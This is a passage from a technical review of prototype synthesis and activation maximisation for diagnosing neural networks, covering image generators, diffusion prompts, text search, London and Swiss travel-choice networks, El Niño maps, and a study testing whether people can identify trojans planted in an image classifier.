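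The new version therefore rewards differences between prototypes of the same class, as *Feature Visualization* had done for internal units. It also replaces the class score with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. This should reduce the gain from making a strong feature stronger. Strong natural features still tended to hide the subtle ones, and Tagade and Rumbelow concluded that the method would need larger batches and careful tuning to find trojans reliably.

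The priors were deliberately weak. A stronger prior might have made the features easier to recognise, but it might also have added plausible details unrelated to what the network learned.

### Image generators and the trade-off

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a much stronger prior. They searched the inputs of an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Its developers had trained it to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activity of an internal layer of CaffeNet. They also trained another network to distinguish the rebuilt pictures from real ones, which pushed the generator to produce more realistic pictures.

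During the search, the weights of both the generator $G$ and the network under study stay fixed, and only the code $y$ changes:

$$\max_y \; S_c(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and clipped each number in the code to a range based on the values that real photographs produce. The resulting pictures looked almost real, but the researchers had tried many settings and chosen the ones that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit, so a clear picture doesn't show that the search succeeded.

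They argue that grass in a prototype of "lawn mower" is evidence that the network responds to grass. This holds when the search can leave the grass out, but a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may draw grass whenever it draws a mower, whether or not the network responds to it.

Reduce the picture to two numbers, $m$ for the amount of mower and $g$ for the amount of grass, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the generator's training photographs the two always went together, so that it can produce only pictures with $m = g$. Here are the prototypes of "lawn mower" for three networks, from a direct search with a small penalty on large values and from a search through the generator:

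| Class score | Direct search | Search through the generator |
|---|---|---|
| $2m$ | Mower without grass | Mower on grass |
| $m + g$ | Mower on grass | Mower on grass |
| $2g$ | Grass without a mower | Mower on grass |

The direct search shows that the third network has learned the wrong thing, but the generator gives a perfect picture of a lawn mower for all three, because their scores are equal whenever $m = g$. Real generators are more flexible, but they also draw some combinations much more easily than others. An analyst can check whether a network relies on the grass by painting over it and seeing whether the score falls. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a similar check on fooling images with repeated patterns, in which removing some of the copies often lowered the score a little.

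A formula also shows the trade-off. Let $P(c|x)$ be the network's probability for the class, let $P(x)$ be the prior's estimate of how common a picture like $x$ is, and maximise

$$\ln P(c|x) + \beta \ln P(x)$$

With $\beta = 0$ there is no prior, and the search finds fooling images. With $\beta = 1$, Bayes' rule makes the sum equal to $\ln P(x|c)$ plus a constant, so the search finds the most probable picture of the class. For the class "cat", this is close to what people usually mean by a typical cat, but one of the two terms in the sum comes from the prior. As $\beta$ grows further, the result approaches the most common kind of picture, regardless of class.

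Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of their prototypes came from the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout. The prototypes of the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those of the ordinary classes often were not.

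In another experiment, the researchers looked at classes whose prototypes rarely showed a whole object, such as "school bus". Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed the bus in a standard view. When they moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the prototype for that class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

These are good tests, and they show that the generator does not hide large differences in what a network has learned, but they don't rule out that it adds features of its own. The altered features appeared because the networks responded to them, whereas the grass in the first row of the table appears even though the network does not respond to it.

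A poor picture is weak evidence of a poor network, because the generator can also be at fault. It drew the faces of people and animals badly for internal units, and its pictures were worse for networks less like CaffeNet. The researchers could not tell whether the pictures were worse because those networks differed from CaffeNet or because they were deeper.

### Diffusion models and reference photographs

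A diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many text-to-image programs, starts with noise and removes it step by step until the picture matches a written description. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes prototypes by searching for the description to give such a model. BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in sentences, chooses words for several blanks in a fixed sentence. The diffusion model draws the result, and the classifier under study scores the picture. The gradient passes back through the whole chain to a short list of vectors in front of BERT's input, and the search changes only those vectors.

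This hardly worked on its own because the gradient was too small after passing through all three models. The researchers added a term that trains BERT towards the words with the best average results so far. With this term, the classifier assigned 75% of pictures to the intended class, compared with 12% without it.

They also compared the optimised prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes. For half of these classes, the classifier relied most on features of the object itself, and for the other half it relied most on incidental features, such as the background. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that the classifier assigned to the intended class. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that optimises vectors which need not correspond to any words.

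| Source of the prompt | Incidental features | Features of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For classes with sensible features, prompting the diffusion model with the class name works almost as well as the search. The model can already draw the object, so a good picture reveals little about the classifier. The search adds much more where the classifier relies on something incidental, which is what a diagnosis is meant to find. However, results varied widely between classes, and DEXTER can reveal only features that a few words can describe and a diffusion model can draw. It might miss a network's reliance on a particular texture or a faint copyright mark. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

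*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real photographs instead of a generator, because it is unclear which parts of a generated picture come from the generator. The method takes random photographs from a class and records how strongly each channel, a group of units that detect the same feature at different positions, responds across each photograph. It then adjusts a new image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution.

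The program compares two distributions by sorting the responses in each and averaging the squared differences between the sorted values. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its responses at four positions in a typical photograph are 9, 8, 0 and 0. In a picture covered with eyes they might be 9, 9, 9 and 9. The average squared difference is then about 41, which strongly pushes the search to remove the extra eyes. Activation maximisation would have kept them if they raised the score. Sorting discards the positions, though, so this comparison alone cannot distinguish eyes in a face from eyes in the sky. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods they tested, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

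VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those from earlier methods such as MACO. One test used CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. For ResNet50, a common image network, CLIP identified the right class for 67% of VITAL's pictures and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 56%, 18% and 66%. In another study, 58 participants' descriptions of VITAL's pictures also came closer to the true class names.

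Strictly speaking, a VITAL picture of a class is not a prototype, because no part of the objective rewards a high class score. It shows what the network detects in typical photographs of the class, which can include features that don't affect the network's answer. If most photographs of lawn mowers include grass, some channels will respond to grass, and the search will reproduce it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for internal units and reduce it by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. They also tried the weighting on classes, but their standard method for classes doesn't use it.

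In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) edit the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer, rather than pixels or words. They look for edits that would help a retrained final layer with the examples that are hardest for it. A diffusion model can then turn the edited lists into pictures, and the researchers report that the changes correspond to misleading cues in the training data. For these pictures they used a classifier built on CLIP, because the diffusion model has to accept the list as input. The pictures aren't prototypes either, but they too can reveal a fault, and everything a person sees in them depends on the diffusion model.

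### Prototypes made of text

Networks that read text pose a different problem, because a program can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't make the word "cat" 1% more like "dog". It also can't try every text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-word sequences.

A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a program can search these embeddings by following the gradient of the score. But the search usually ends between the embeddings of actual words. Suppose two words have embeddings of 0 and 1, and the score is 10 at 0.5 but 0 at both words. The search will stop at 0.5, and rounding to either word loses the entire score. Similarly, nobody can read the vectors that DiffExplainer optimises.

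DEXTER avoids this problem with Gumbel-softmax. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank. The program adds random noise to the scores and picks the word with the highest total, so the diffusion model always receives real words. The noise is distributed so that each word's chance of being picked equals its softmax probability. During backpropagation, the program calculates the gradient as if it had used a weighted mixture of words instead of a single word. This gradient is approximate, but it indicates which words to make more likely.

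Another approach uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ are the embeddings of the present word and a possible replacement, the change in the score $S$ is roughly

$$\Delta S \approx \nabla_e S \cdot (e_{new} - e_{old})$$

The program can estimate the effect of every replacement word in the vocabulary with little compute. The estimate is often wrong for a change as large as a whole word, so the program then runs the network on a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

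Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar built on this approach in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), where "dreaming" is another word for activation maximisation. Without a prior, such a search tends to produce gibberish, the textual equivalent of a fooling image. Their prior is fluency, which they measure by how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of $n$ words, the search maximises

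$$A(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $A(t)$ is the activation that the text $t$ produces, and the sum measures how surprising its words are. The method can raise an output score, a single internal unit or a combination of units.

The program keeps a set of texts for a range of values of $\lambda$. They run from fluent texts with a modest activation to strange ones with a high activation, so an analyst can see how much activation is lost as the text becomes more natural. Makers of image prototypes could also publish pictures for several strengths of prior, but they usually show only the setting that looked best.

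## Diagnosing networks trained on tables and measurements

A prototype made from a table is a row of numbers, so an analyst must know the subject to judge whether it makes sense. Alwosheel and colleagues tried this on travel data and published enough figures for readers to check their conclusions.

### The London network

The data describe trips that people in London actually made by car, public transport or bicycle, or on foot. Alwosheel and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 27 to 13 by dropping or merging redundant ones. They removed cycling because it made up only 3% of the trips and rare classes can make a network unreliable. They also removed trips of less than two minutes. That left 77,638 trips in three modes.

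The network has one hidden layer and 173 parameters, or about 450 trips per parameter. The researchers split the trips into five parts and trained the network five times, each time testing it on a different part and training it on the other four. They measured the fit by the log-likelihood, which is the training error (the sum of $-\ln P$) with its sign reversed. Values closer to zero are better.

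The log-likelihood was −43,477 for the network and −50,704 for a standard discrete choice model. The network gave the chosen mode a geometric average probability of about 0.57 per trip, against 0.52 for the choice model and 0.33 for guessing. The network probably does predict better, because the researchers scored the choice model on the same trips they had fitted it to, which inflates its score. The network classified 83% of driving trips correctly, 72% of public transport trips and 69% of walks.

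The researchers then made five prototypes for each mode, with $\lambda = 0.005$. They recommend this value for future work, partly because it also worked well for images. This is weak support, because the image study penalised the code of a picture generator rather than the input itself, and the same value can have very different effects in the two cases.

The table gives the range of the five prototypes for each mode. It also gives the average in the data and the midpoint between the lowest and highest values. The penalty pulls each attribute toward this midpoint.

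| Attribute | Average | Midpoint | Driving | Public transport | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving cost (£) | 1.91 | 8.61 | 6.25–6.42 | 8.94–9.47 | 8.36–8.79 |
| Public transport cost (£) | 1.56 | 6.75 | 3.63–3.81 | 7.60–7.79 | 8.68–8.82 |
| Driving time (hours) | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.22–0.28 | 1.31–1.37 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Public transport time (hours) | 0.47 | 1.38 | 2.47–2.51 | 0.89–0.92 | 1.58–1.63 |
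| Walking time (hours) | 1.15 | 4.66 | 4.65–5.27 | 3.06–3.20 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Distance (km) | 4.7 | 20.5 | 13.0–16.0 | 16.4–17.5 | 0.18–0.20 |
| Traffic variability (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Public transport interchanges | 0.38 | 2 | 2.08–2.29 | 1.61–1.77 | 1.65–1.72 |
| Driving licence (0 or 1) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Household cars (0 to 2) | 0.99 | 1 | 1.16–1.18 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.70–0.74 |
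| Bus fare (0 free, 1 full) | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.45–0.51 |
| Female (0 or 1) | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Age | 39.5 | 52 | 48–53 | 48–49 | 39–41 |

The main pattern is sensible, because the chosen mode is always the quickest. In the driving prototypes, the car takes about 15 minutes and public transport about two and a half hours. The walking prototypes are trips of about 200 metres, which take four minutes on foot. The driving prototypes also have more cars in the household and steadier traffic than the others.

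Alwosheel and colleagues also call the prototypes realistic, since people do drive 13 to 16 km and walk 200 metres. But the attributes are implausible in combination. A car that covers 16 km in 16 minutes averages about 60 km/h in a straight line, while the averages in the data imply about 16 km/h. In the walking prototypes, the same 200 metres would take half an hour by car and more than an hour and a half by public transport, at a fare of almost £9. Hardly any real trip can have such combinations, and clipping could not prevent them because it treats each attribute separately.

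The fares are also strange, although the researchers do not discuss them. Public transport costs about £3.70 in the driving prototypes and £7.70 in the public transport ones, which would suggest that higher fares attract passengers. The network may have learned a real association, for example because expensive journeys are often long rail journeys to places where it is hard to park. That association would still be a poor guide to what happens when fares go up.

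### The missing driving licence

The researchers expected the driving prototypes to show a traveller with a licence, but the public transport prototypes had higher values for the licence. They suggested that the licence might be irrelevant to the predictions or that something might be wrong with the data. When they checked, they found that the "driving" category also includes car passengers and people in taxis, who don't need a licence.

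This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the result. In the discrete choice model that the researchers fitted to the same trips, passengers and taxis included, having a licence multiplies the odds of driving by 2.7 (the coefficient is 0.994, 44 times its standard error). The data therefore do contain a clear link between having a licence and going by car.

The anomaly is also smaller than it looks. The published table of prototypes colours high values red and low ones blue, which makes even small differences stand out. The average value for the licence is 0.45 in the driving prototypes and 0.54 in the public transport ones. Both are close to the midpoint of 0.5, and the driving values alone range from 0.41 to 0.52, which is wider than the gap between the two averages.

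One can calculate the choice model's own prototype of driving from the printed coefficients, using the squared penalty, $\lambda = 0.005$ and the same ranges. The calculation below leaves out three small terms that combine cost with age, distance and sex, and ignores walking, which is extremely unlikely on such long trips.

| Attribute | Choice model's prototype | Network's prototypes |
|---|---|---|
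| Driving time (hours) | 0.59 | 0.22–0.28 |
| Public transport time (hours) | 2.18 | 2.47–2.51 |
| Household cars | 1.10 | 1.16–1.18 |
| Traffic variability | 0.45 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Interchanges | 1.78 | 2.08–2.29 |
| Driving licence | 0.52 | 0.41–0.52 |

The researchers' expectation was correct for travellers but not for prototypes, because even a model in which the licence clearly matters would produce a driving prototype with a licence value of only 0.52. As in the worked example of car and train, a search with a penalty leaves each attribute at a distance from the midpoint proportional to its weight. Over the full ranges in the data, public transport time weighs about 17 times as much as the licence.

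The network's values are still slightly on the wrong side of the midpoint. Saturation may be part of the reason, because the gradient for the licence is almost zero once the extreme travel times have pushed the probability close to 1. The network may also have learned that a licence matters little for this kind of trip, or it may have learned the wrong relation. An analyst could check by switching the licence from 0 to 1 in real trips, with everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the probability of driving goes up.

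### Checking the prototypes against the choice model

Alwosheel and colleagues also checked the prototypes by feeding them into the choice model, whose structure they trust in advance. The choice model gave every prototype a probability above 0.99 for the intended mode: 0.9999 for all the driving prototypes, about 0.997 for public transport and 0.999 for walking. The researchers took this as validation.

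The check rules out some serious faults. If the network had learned that people prefer slow modes, its prototypes would have had slow cars for driving, and the choice model would have given them very low probabilities. But the travel times alone almost guarantee the result. The choice model subtracts 6.11 from a mode's utility for every hour of travel. In the first driving prototype, the car is 2.25 hours quicker than public transport, which gives it a utility advantage of about 13.7 and multiplies the odds of driving by roughly 900,000.

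The prototype's other values can do little to offset that. If the traveller in the first driving prototype had no licence, no car in the household and the most variable traffic in the data, the printed coefficients would still give a probability of driving of about 0.999. The check would therefore have passed a network that had learned all three relations backwards.

The researchers also compared the importance of the attributes by multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the attribute's 20th and 80th percentiles. Choice modellers call the result a part-worth utility. Travel time had the highest at 4.30, followed by car ownership at 2.78 and traffic variability at 1.04. The researchers count this as confirmation because all three stand out in the prototypes. But the licence came next at 0.994, almost the same as traffic variability, and the prototypes do not agree with that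 result.

Alwosheel and colleagues write that all the coefficients in the choice model have the expected sign, but the coefficient for interchanges is +0.767, which means that an extra change of train or bus makes public transport more attractive. The plus sign is probably not a misprint, because the printed coefficients give driving a probability of about 0.0024 for the first public transport prototype, close to the published 0.0025. With a minus sign, the probability would be about 0.035.

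The network's prototypes show the opposite pattern, with more interchanges for driving than for public transport, but the high probabilities hid this disagreement. The prototypes' pattern agrees with common sense, so the network looks better on this attribute than the model used to check it.

A choice model can give a coefficient the wrong sign even when the data and the calculation are correct. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) points out that discrete choice models and machine learning both rely mainly on associations in the data, without establishing causes. For example, journeys with several interchanges might tend to end in places with little parking. Parking is not among the 13 attributes, so the coefficient for interchanges would also reflect the effect of scarce parking. So when a prototype and a choice model disagree, the analyst can't assume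 that the network is at fault.

### A network that was meant to fail

The London network was good as far as anyone knew, so it could not be used to test whether prototypes reveal a network's faults. To test this, Alwosheel and colleagues used their Swiss data, which contain 9,036 survey choices between the car, the train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway. Each option is described only by its time and cost.

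They first trained a sensible network. Its log-likelihood was −6,486, against −6,715 for a choice model, and its prototypes mostly looked as expected. In the prototypes for the train, the train is the slowest option, at 150 minutes, but it costs only 11 francs, while the car costs 94 and Swissmetro 253.

They then deliberately trained a network that was far too large, with two hidden layers of 500 units. It had about 255,000 adjustable numbers for some 7,200 training choices, enough to memorise chance patterns in the data. It predicted 94% of the choices in the training data but only 63% in the test data. The average error of its probabilities on the test data was 2.09, worse than the 1.10 it would have got by giving the three options equal probabilities.

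Some of the network's prototypes made no sense. In the first train prototype, the train costs 463 francs and takes 163 minutes, while the car costs 87 francs and takes 145 minutes. Nobody who cares about time and money would choose that train, and the researchers concluded that an analyst could not trust the network.

This test was easy, as they acknowledge, because the gap between training and test performance had already exposed the problem. Even so, many of the bad network's prototypes would have passed a simple check that no other option is both cheaper and quicker than the supposedly chosen one. All five train prototypes and one of the five car prototypes fail this check, but all five Swissmetro prototypes pass. An analyst who had looked only at Swissmetro might have accepted the network.

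All 15 prototypes from the sensible Swiss network and all 15 from London pass the same criterion, so it separates the good networks from the bad one without relying on anyone's impression of what looks right. That matters because the method depends on the analyst's judgement, which the researchers list among its limitations, though they don't think it is necessarily a disadvantage. The criterion can't replace that judgement, because it covers only time and cost and would not have picked up the licence or the interchanges.

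Alwosheel and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the method on only two datasets and removed cycling instead of studying how prototypes behave for a rare class. They suggest that a generative model, which learns to produce realistic data, might provide better starting trips than a normal distribution.

### What a harder test would involve

A harder test would use a network that predicts well on the test set but has learned something wrong. One could simulate travellers with known preferences and construct the data so that an attribute with no effect on their choices, such as the colour of their front door, correlates with driving. If the correlation holds in both the training and the test data, a network that relies on it will still score well. A second network, trained on data without the correlation, would serve as the control. Analysts would then judge the prototypes of both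 networks without knowing which was which. The results should include how often they rejected the control, because an analyst who rejected every network would also detect every faulty one.

The same researchers have already used simulated travellers to test a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, in *Why did you predict that?* (Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2021). This method starts from the score for one prediction and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs. The result is a heat map showing which inputs counted for or against that prediction.

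They simulated three sets of 10,000 travellers, each choosing once among three options with two attributes. In the first set, higher values of both attributes made an option less attractive. In the second, they made it more attractive, and in the third, the second attribute had no effect. Small networks predicted the choices almost as well as the formula that generated them. In the examples shown, the heat maps had the expected signs, and the attribute with no effect received almost no relevance. The same test could be used on prototypes. In the third set, the penalty should keep the second attribute close to its midpoint, whichever option the prototype represents.

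The heat maps also show how the licence affected two predictions by a new network, which the researchers trained on the London trips with 12 attributes instead of 13. For a middle-aged woman with a licence and two cars, the licence counted towards the prediction that she would drive. For another traveller, who went by car but had no licence, the lack of one had a negligible effect. The network was also unsure about this second trip, and the researchers were willing to accept a few results they could not explain. Two trips and a different network can't establish what the 2019 network had learned, but they are consistent with the licence mattering for some trips and not for others.

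Tests of this kind should also include changes to real trips. *An Explainable AI Approach to Travel Mode Choice Modeling*, a master's thesis, examined a travel model built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Four standard explanation methods showed plausible effects for the attributes, but systematic changes to car travel times could make the model respond in ways that made no sense as human behaviour. Prototypes were not among the four methods, but an analyst who relied on them could be misled in the same way. A prototype with a quick car trip shows that the probability of driving is high there, but not that it rises steadily as an ordinary trip gets quicker.

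### El Niño as a prototype

Climate researchers have a better standard for judging a prototype, because they can compare it with measurements. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, call the technique backwards optimisation. Their first network distinguishes El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from La Niña, its cool counterpart. Its input is a map of monthly sea-surface temperatures, given as differences from normal at each place.

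They made a prototype of El Niño by maximising its log probability, starting from a map of zeros, which represents normal ocean temperatures everywhere. Starting from random noise gave much the same result.

The network has two hidden layers of eight units each. Toms and colleagues trained it on 654 months, mostly from before 1990, and it classified all of the 168 later months correctly. In the tropical Pacific, its prototype closely resembled the average of the 337 observed El Niño months in both the pattern and the size of the temperature differences. Elsewhere, for example in the Atlantic, some of the differences had the wrong size or sign. Toms and colleagues note that these regions are not usually considered part of the main El Niño pattern, and heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation gave them little importance.

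This comparison depends less on the analyst's expectations than the one in London, since anyone can look at the two maps. But matching the average map is not a very demanding test. Toms and colleagues trained the network with a heavy penalty on the weights of its first layer, to make it use more of the map. In a simple linear classifier, such a penalty pushes the weights towards the difference between the average maps of the two classes. If the penalty had a similar effect in their network, the prototype would resemble the observed average even if the network did not need all of that pattern.

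The task was also easy, because Toms and colleagues had labelled the months by the average temperature in one rectangle of the tropical Pacific, which is part of the map. A program that averaged those temperatures would get almost every month right. They also tried a linear regression, which was right for only 81.5% of the months, and concluded that nonlinear relations were important. But their regression compared the whole map with a fixed pattern, so irrelevant regions may have lowered its accuracy.

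A second network had the harder task of predicting whether a place near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal about 60 days later. Its accuracy was 67%. The prototype for warm weather highlighted the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, both of which earlier research had linked to temperatures near that coast.

Toms and colleagues then trained more networks for other intervals, using ocean maps from 180 days before the weather to 60 days after it. For long-range predictions, the prototypes emphasised the tropical Pacific. When the ocean map and the weather were from the same time, the prototypes emphasised the North Pacific, while a regression still highlighted the tropics. The networks' result agrees with earlier research, which found that the North Pacific separately affects the region's temperatures. These prototypes are stronger evidence than the El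 Niño map, because the label was not calculated from the input and the prototypes changed in a way that made physical sense. However, the networks were only slightly more accurate than the regression. They also had less independent data than the 18,000 training samples suggest, because the researchers interpolated the daily ocean maps from monthly ones.

A single prototype can hide differences within a class. The El Niño network's prototype combines two kinds of El Niño, one that mainly warms the eastern Pacific, as in 1998, and one that mainly warms the central Pacific, as in 1987. The heat maps for individual months distinguished the two, showing that the network relied on different parts of the ocean for each.

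Researchers can also use the search to study the weather instead of the network. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) applied it to NeuralGCM, a climate model that is partly a neural network. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave to make it as severe as they could, which made the simulated heatwave nearly 3.7°C hotter. The changes strengthened known atmospheric patterns, including blocking, in which a stationary weather system keeps others away. The researchers took this as a sign that the result was physically sound. Toms and colleagues made much the same check.

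### Recent work on tables

Several recent studies of networks trained on tables use methods other than prototypes, even where prototypes would be easy to make. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a small network to predict diabetes from eight attributes, such as glucose level, age and body mass index. They used activation maximisation for image networks, but for the diabetes network they chose Sobol analysis, which measures how much of the variance in the output comes from each input. For example, if the output is $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the two inputs are independent with equal variance, $x_1$ accounts for a fifth of the output's variance and $x_2$ for four fifths.

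The analysis ranked glucose, body mass index and age highest. When Miao and Matveev trained a network on only these three attributes and insulin, its test accuracy was about 80%, close to the 82.5% of the network trained on all eight. A network trained on the other four reached about 69%. These results confirmed that the method had found useful attributes.

But Sobol analysis does not show the direction of an effect. The shares would be the same for $x_1 - 2x_2$, so a network that wrongly treats high glucose as protecting against diabetes could get the same ranking as a correct one. A prototype of a diabetic patient would expose that mistake. But a prototype could easily miss a weaker effect, as the London licence did, so the two methods complement each other.

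Others build the network so that people can read part of it from the start. *DeepLogit* (2025) first fits a simple choice model, then holds fixed the coefficients that need to stay readable and adds more flexible terms. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026), Karolczak and Stefanowski use a network that compares a patient with learned prototypes. Each prototype is a combination of test results, expressed in categories that doctors already use, such as whether a result is within the normal range.

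## What people find out about image classifiers from prototypes

An analyst who notices something odd in a prototype can predict a mistake the network will make, then collect photographs to test the prediction. Tagade and Rumbelow did this for two classes in ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet. Such a test can't show how many faults the prototypes failed to reveal, so other researchers have trained faults into a network on purpose and asked people to identify them from synthesised pictures. A third group of experiments compares how well synthesised pictures and real photographs show what a network responds to.

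### Academic gowns and mortarboards

The prototype of "academic gown" prominently shows a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. They collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned wearers and 50 of darker-skinned wearers from the internet, and kept the two sets similar in image quality, setting and size. The network correctly classified 72.5% of the lighter-skinned wearers and 60% of the darker-skinned ones. It gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.62 for lighter-skinned wearers and 0.54 for darker-skinned ones.

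The gap in accuracy is 12.5 percentage points. With 50 photographs in each group, its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{50} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from a 31-point disadvantage for darker-skinned wearers to a 6-point advantage. If skin colour made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about one time in eleven.

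The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. A score of 72.5% is impossible with 50 photographs, since 36 correct answers would be 72% and 37 would be 74%. Groups of 40 would give both published percentages exactly, with 29 correct (72.5%) and 24 correct (60%), but the margin of error on the difference would then be about 21 points. A test would need about 220 photographs per group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 12.5 points.

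So the result is in the predicted direction but doesn't establish the bias. Even if the gap is real, it might have another cause, because photographs from different places may also show gowns of different colours and cuts. Changing only the skin colour in the same photographs would be a better test. Tagade and Rumbelow found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training photographs. This makes the bias more plausible, but it also means someone could have predicted it from the training data without making a prototype.

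The other prediction was about mortarboards, the flat square caps that graduates wear. The mortarboard prototype has a much fainter face than the gown prototype does, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected the network to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when the picture also contained a face. They tested this prediction on photographs of mortarboards with and without faces, and made sure that the ones with faces contained no gowns.

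| Photographs of mortarboards | Correct | Probability of "mortarboard" | Probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| With a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The 22-point gap is better evidence, since the margin of error would be about 15 points with 50 photographs in each group. But Tagade and Rumbelow don't give the group sizes, and 92.3% could mean as few as 12 correct out of 13, in which case the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

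The prediction also included which wrong answer the network would give, "academic gown". In photographs with faces, the probability of that class rose fivefold, while the total for the 998 remaining classes fell from 0.18 to 0.08. These photographs are also busier, which might lower accuracy, but clutter alone would probably spread the probability lost by the correct class over many classes.

Someone might have guessed this without a prototype too, since graduates usually wear the cap and the gown together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation in a way that takes such guesses into account:

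$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Tagade and Rumbelow's tests are relevant only to the first term, because they didn't ask anyone to predict the network's mistakes without the prototypes. They also don't explain how they chose these two classes out of 1,000, so their two successes can't show how often such predictions come true.

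The survey has a similar measure for repairs, based on how much more often people fix an error when they have the explanation. Tagade and Rumbelow suggest retraining the network on more varied photographs of gowns but don't report trying it.

### Twelve planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so we can't count the ones an analyst missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training 12 trojans into ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared in the picture.

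Four of the triggers were patches, small images pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Four were styles, which changed the look of the whole photograph. The network labelled a picture redrawn in the texture of elephant skin "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects. For example, the network labelled any photograph containing a fork "cicada". Half of the patches and styles worked only on one class of photograph. A green star, for instance, made the network label a wallet "orangutan" but was meant to have no effect on photographs of other classes.

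To plant the trojans, the researchers trained the network for two more rounds on data that included wrongly labelled pictures with the triggers. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 points. On new photographs, the patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the objects 31% to 43%.

For each trojan, the researchers then made 100 pictures with each of nine methods and kept the ten from each method that best met its objective. They showed each method's pictures to 100 people and asked which of eight options the pictures reminded them of. One option was the trigger, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

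Two of the methods made ordinary prototypes by maximising the class score. One searched over the waves that make up a picture, the Fourier representation that *Feature Visualization* uses. The other searched over the weights of a CPPN, a small extra network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position.

The most successful single method, RFLA-Perturb, searches for a patch instead of a whole picture. It adjusts the internal activity of an image generator until the generator draws a patch that makes the network give the target answer when the patch is pasted into photographs of other things. SNAFUE starts from such patches and looks for real pictures that produce similar activity in the network. TABOR is an older method designed to recover trojans.

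The table gives the percentage of people who picked the right trigger, averaged over the trojans of each kind.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Prototypes, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

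People who saw the Fourier prototypes did no better than guessing, while those who saw the CPPN prototypes did three times as well. Both methods maximised the same class scores in the same network and differed mainly in how they represented the picture. An analyst who had tried only the Fourier version might have concluded that the network had no hidden problems.

People also recognised some CPPN prototypes far more easily than others. Of the 100 people who saw them, 97 identified the smiley emoji but only one identified the strawberry, although both fooled the network more than 90% of the time. Nobody identified the elephant skin or the wood grain. Guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers for each, so these pictures must have misled people by resembling one of the wrong options.

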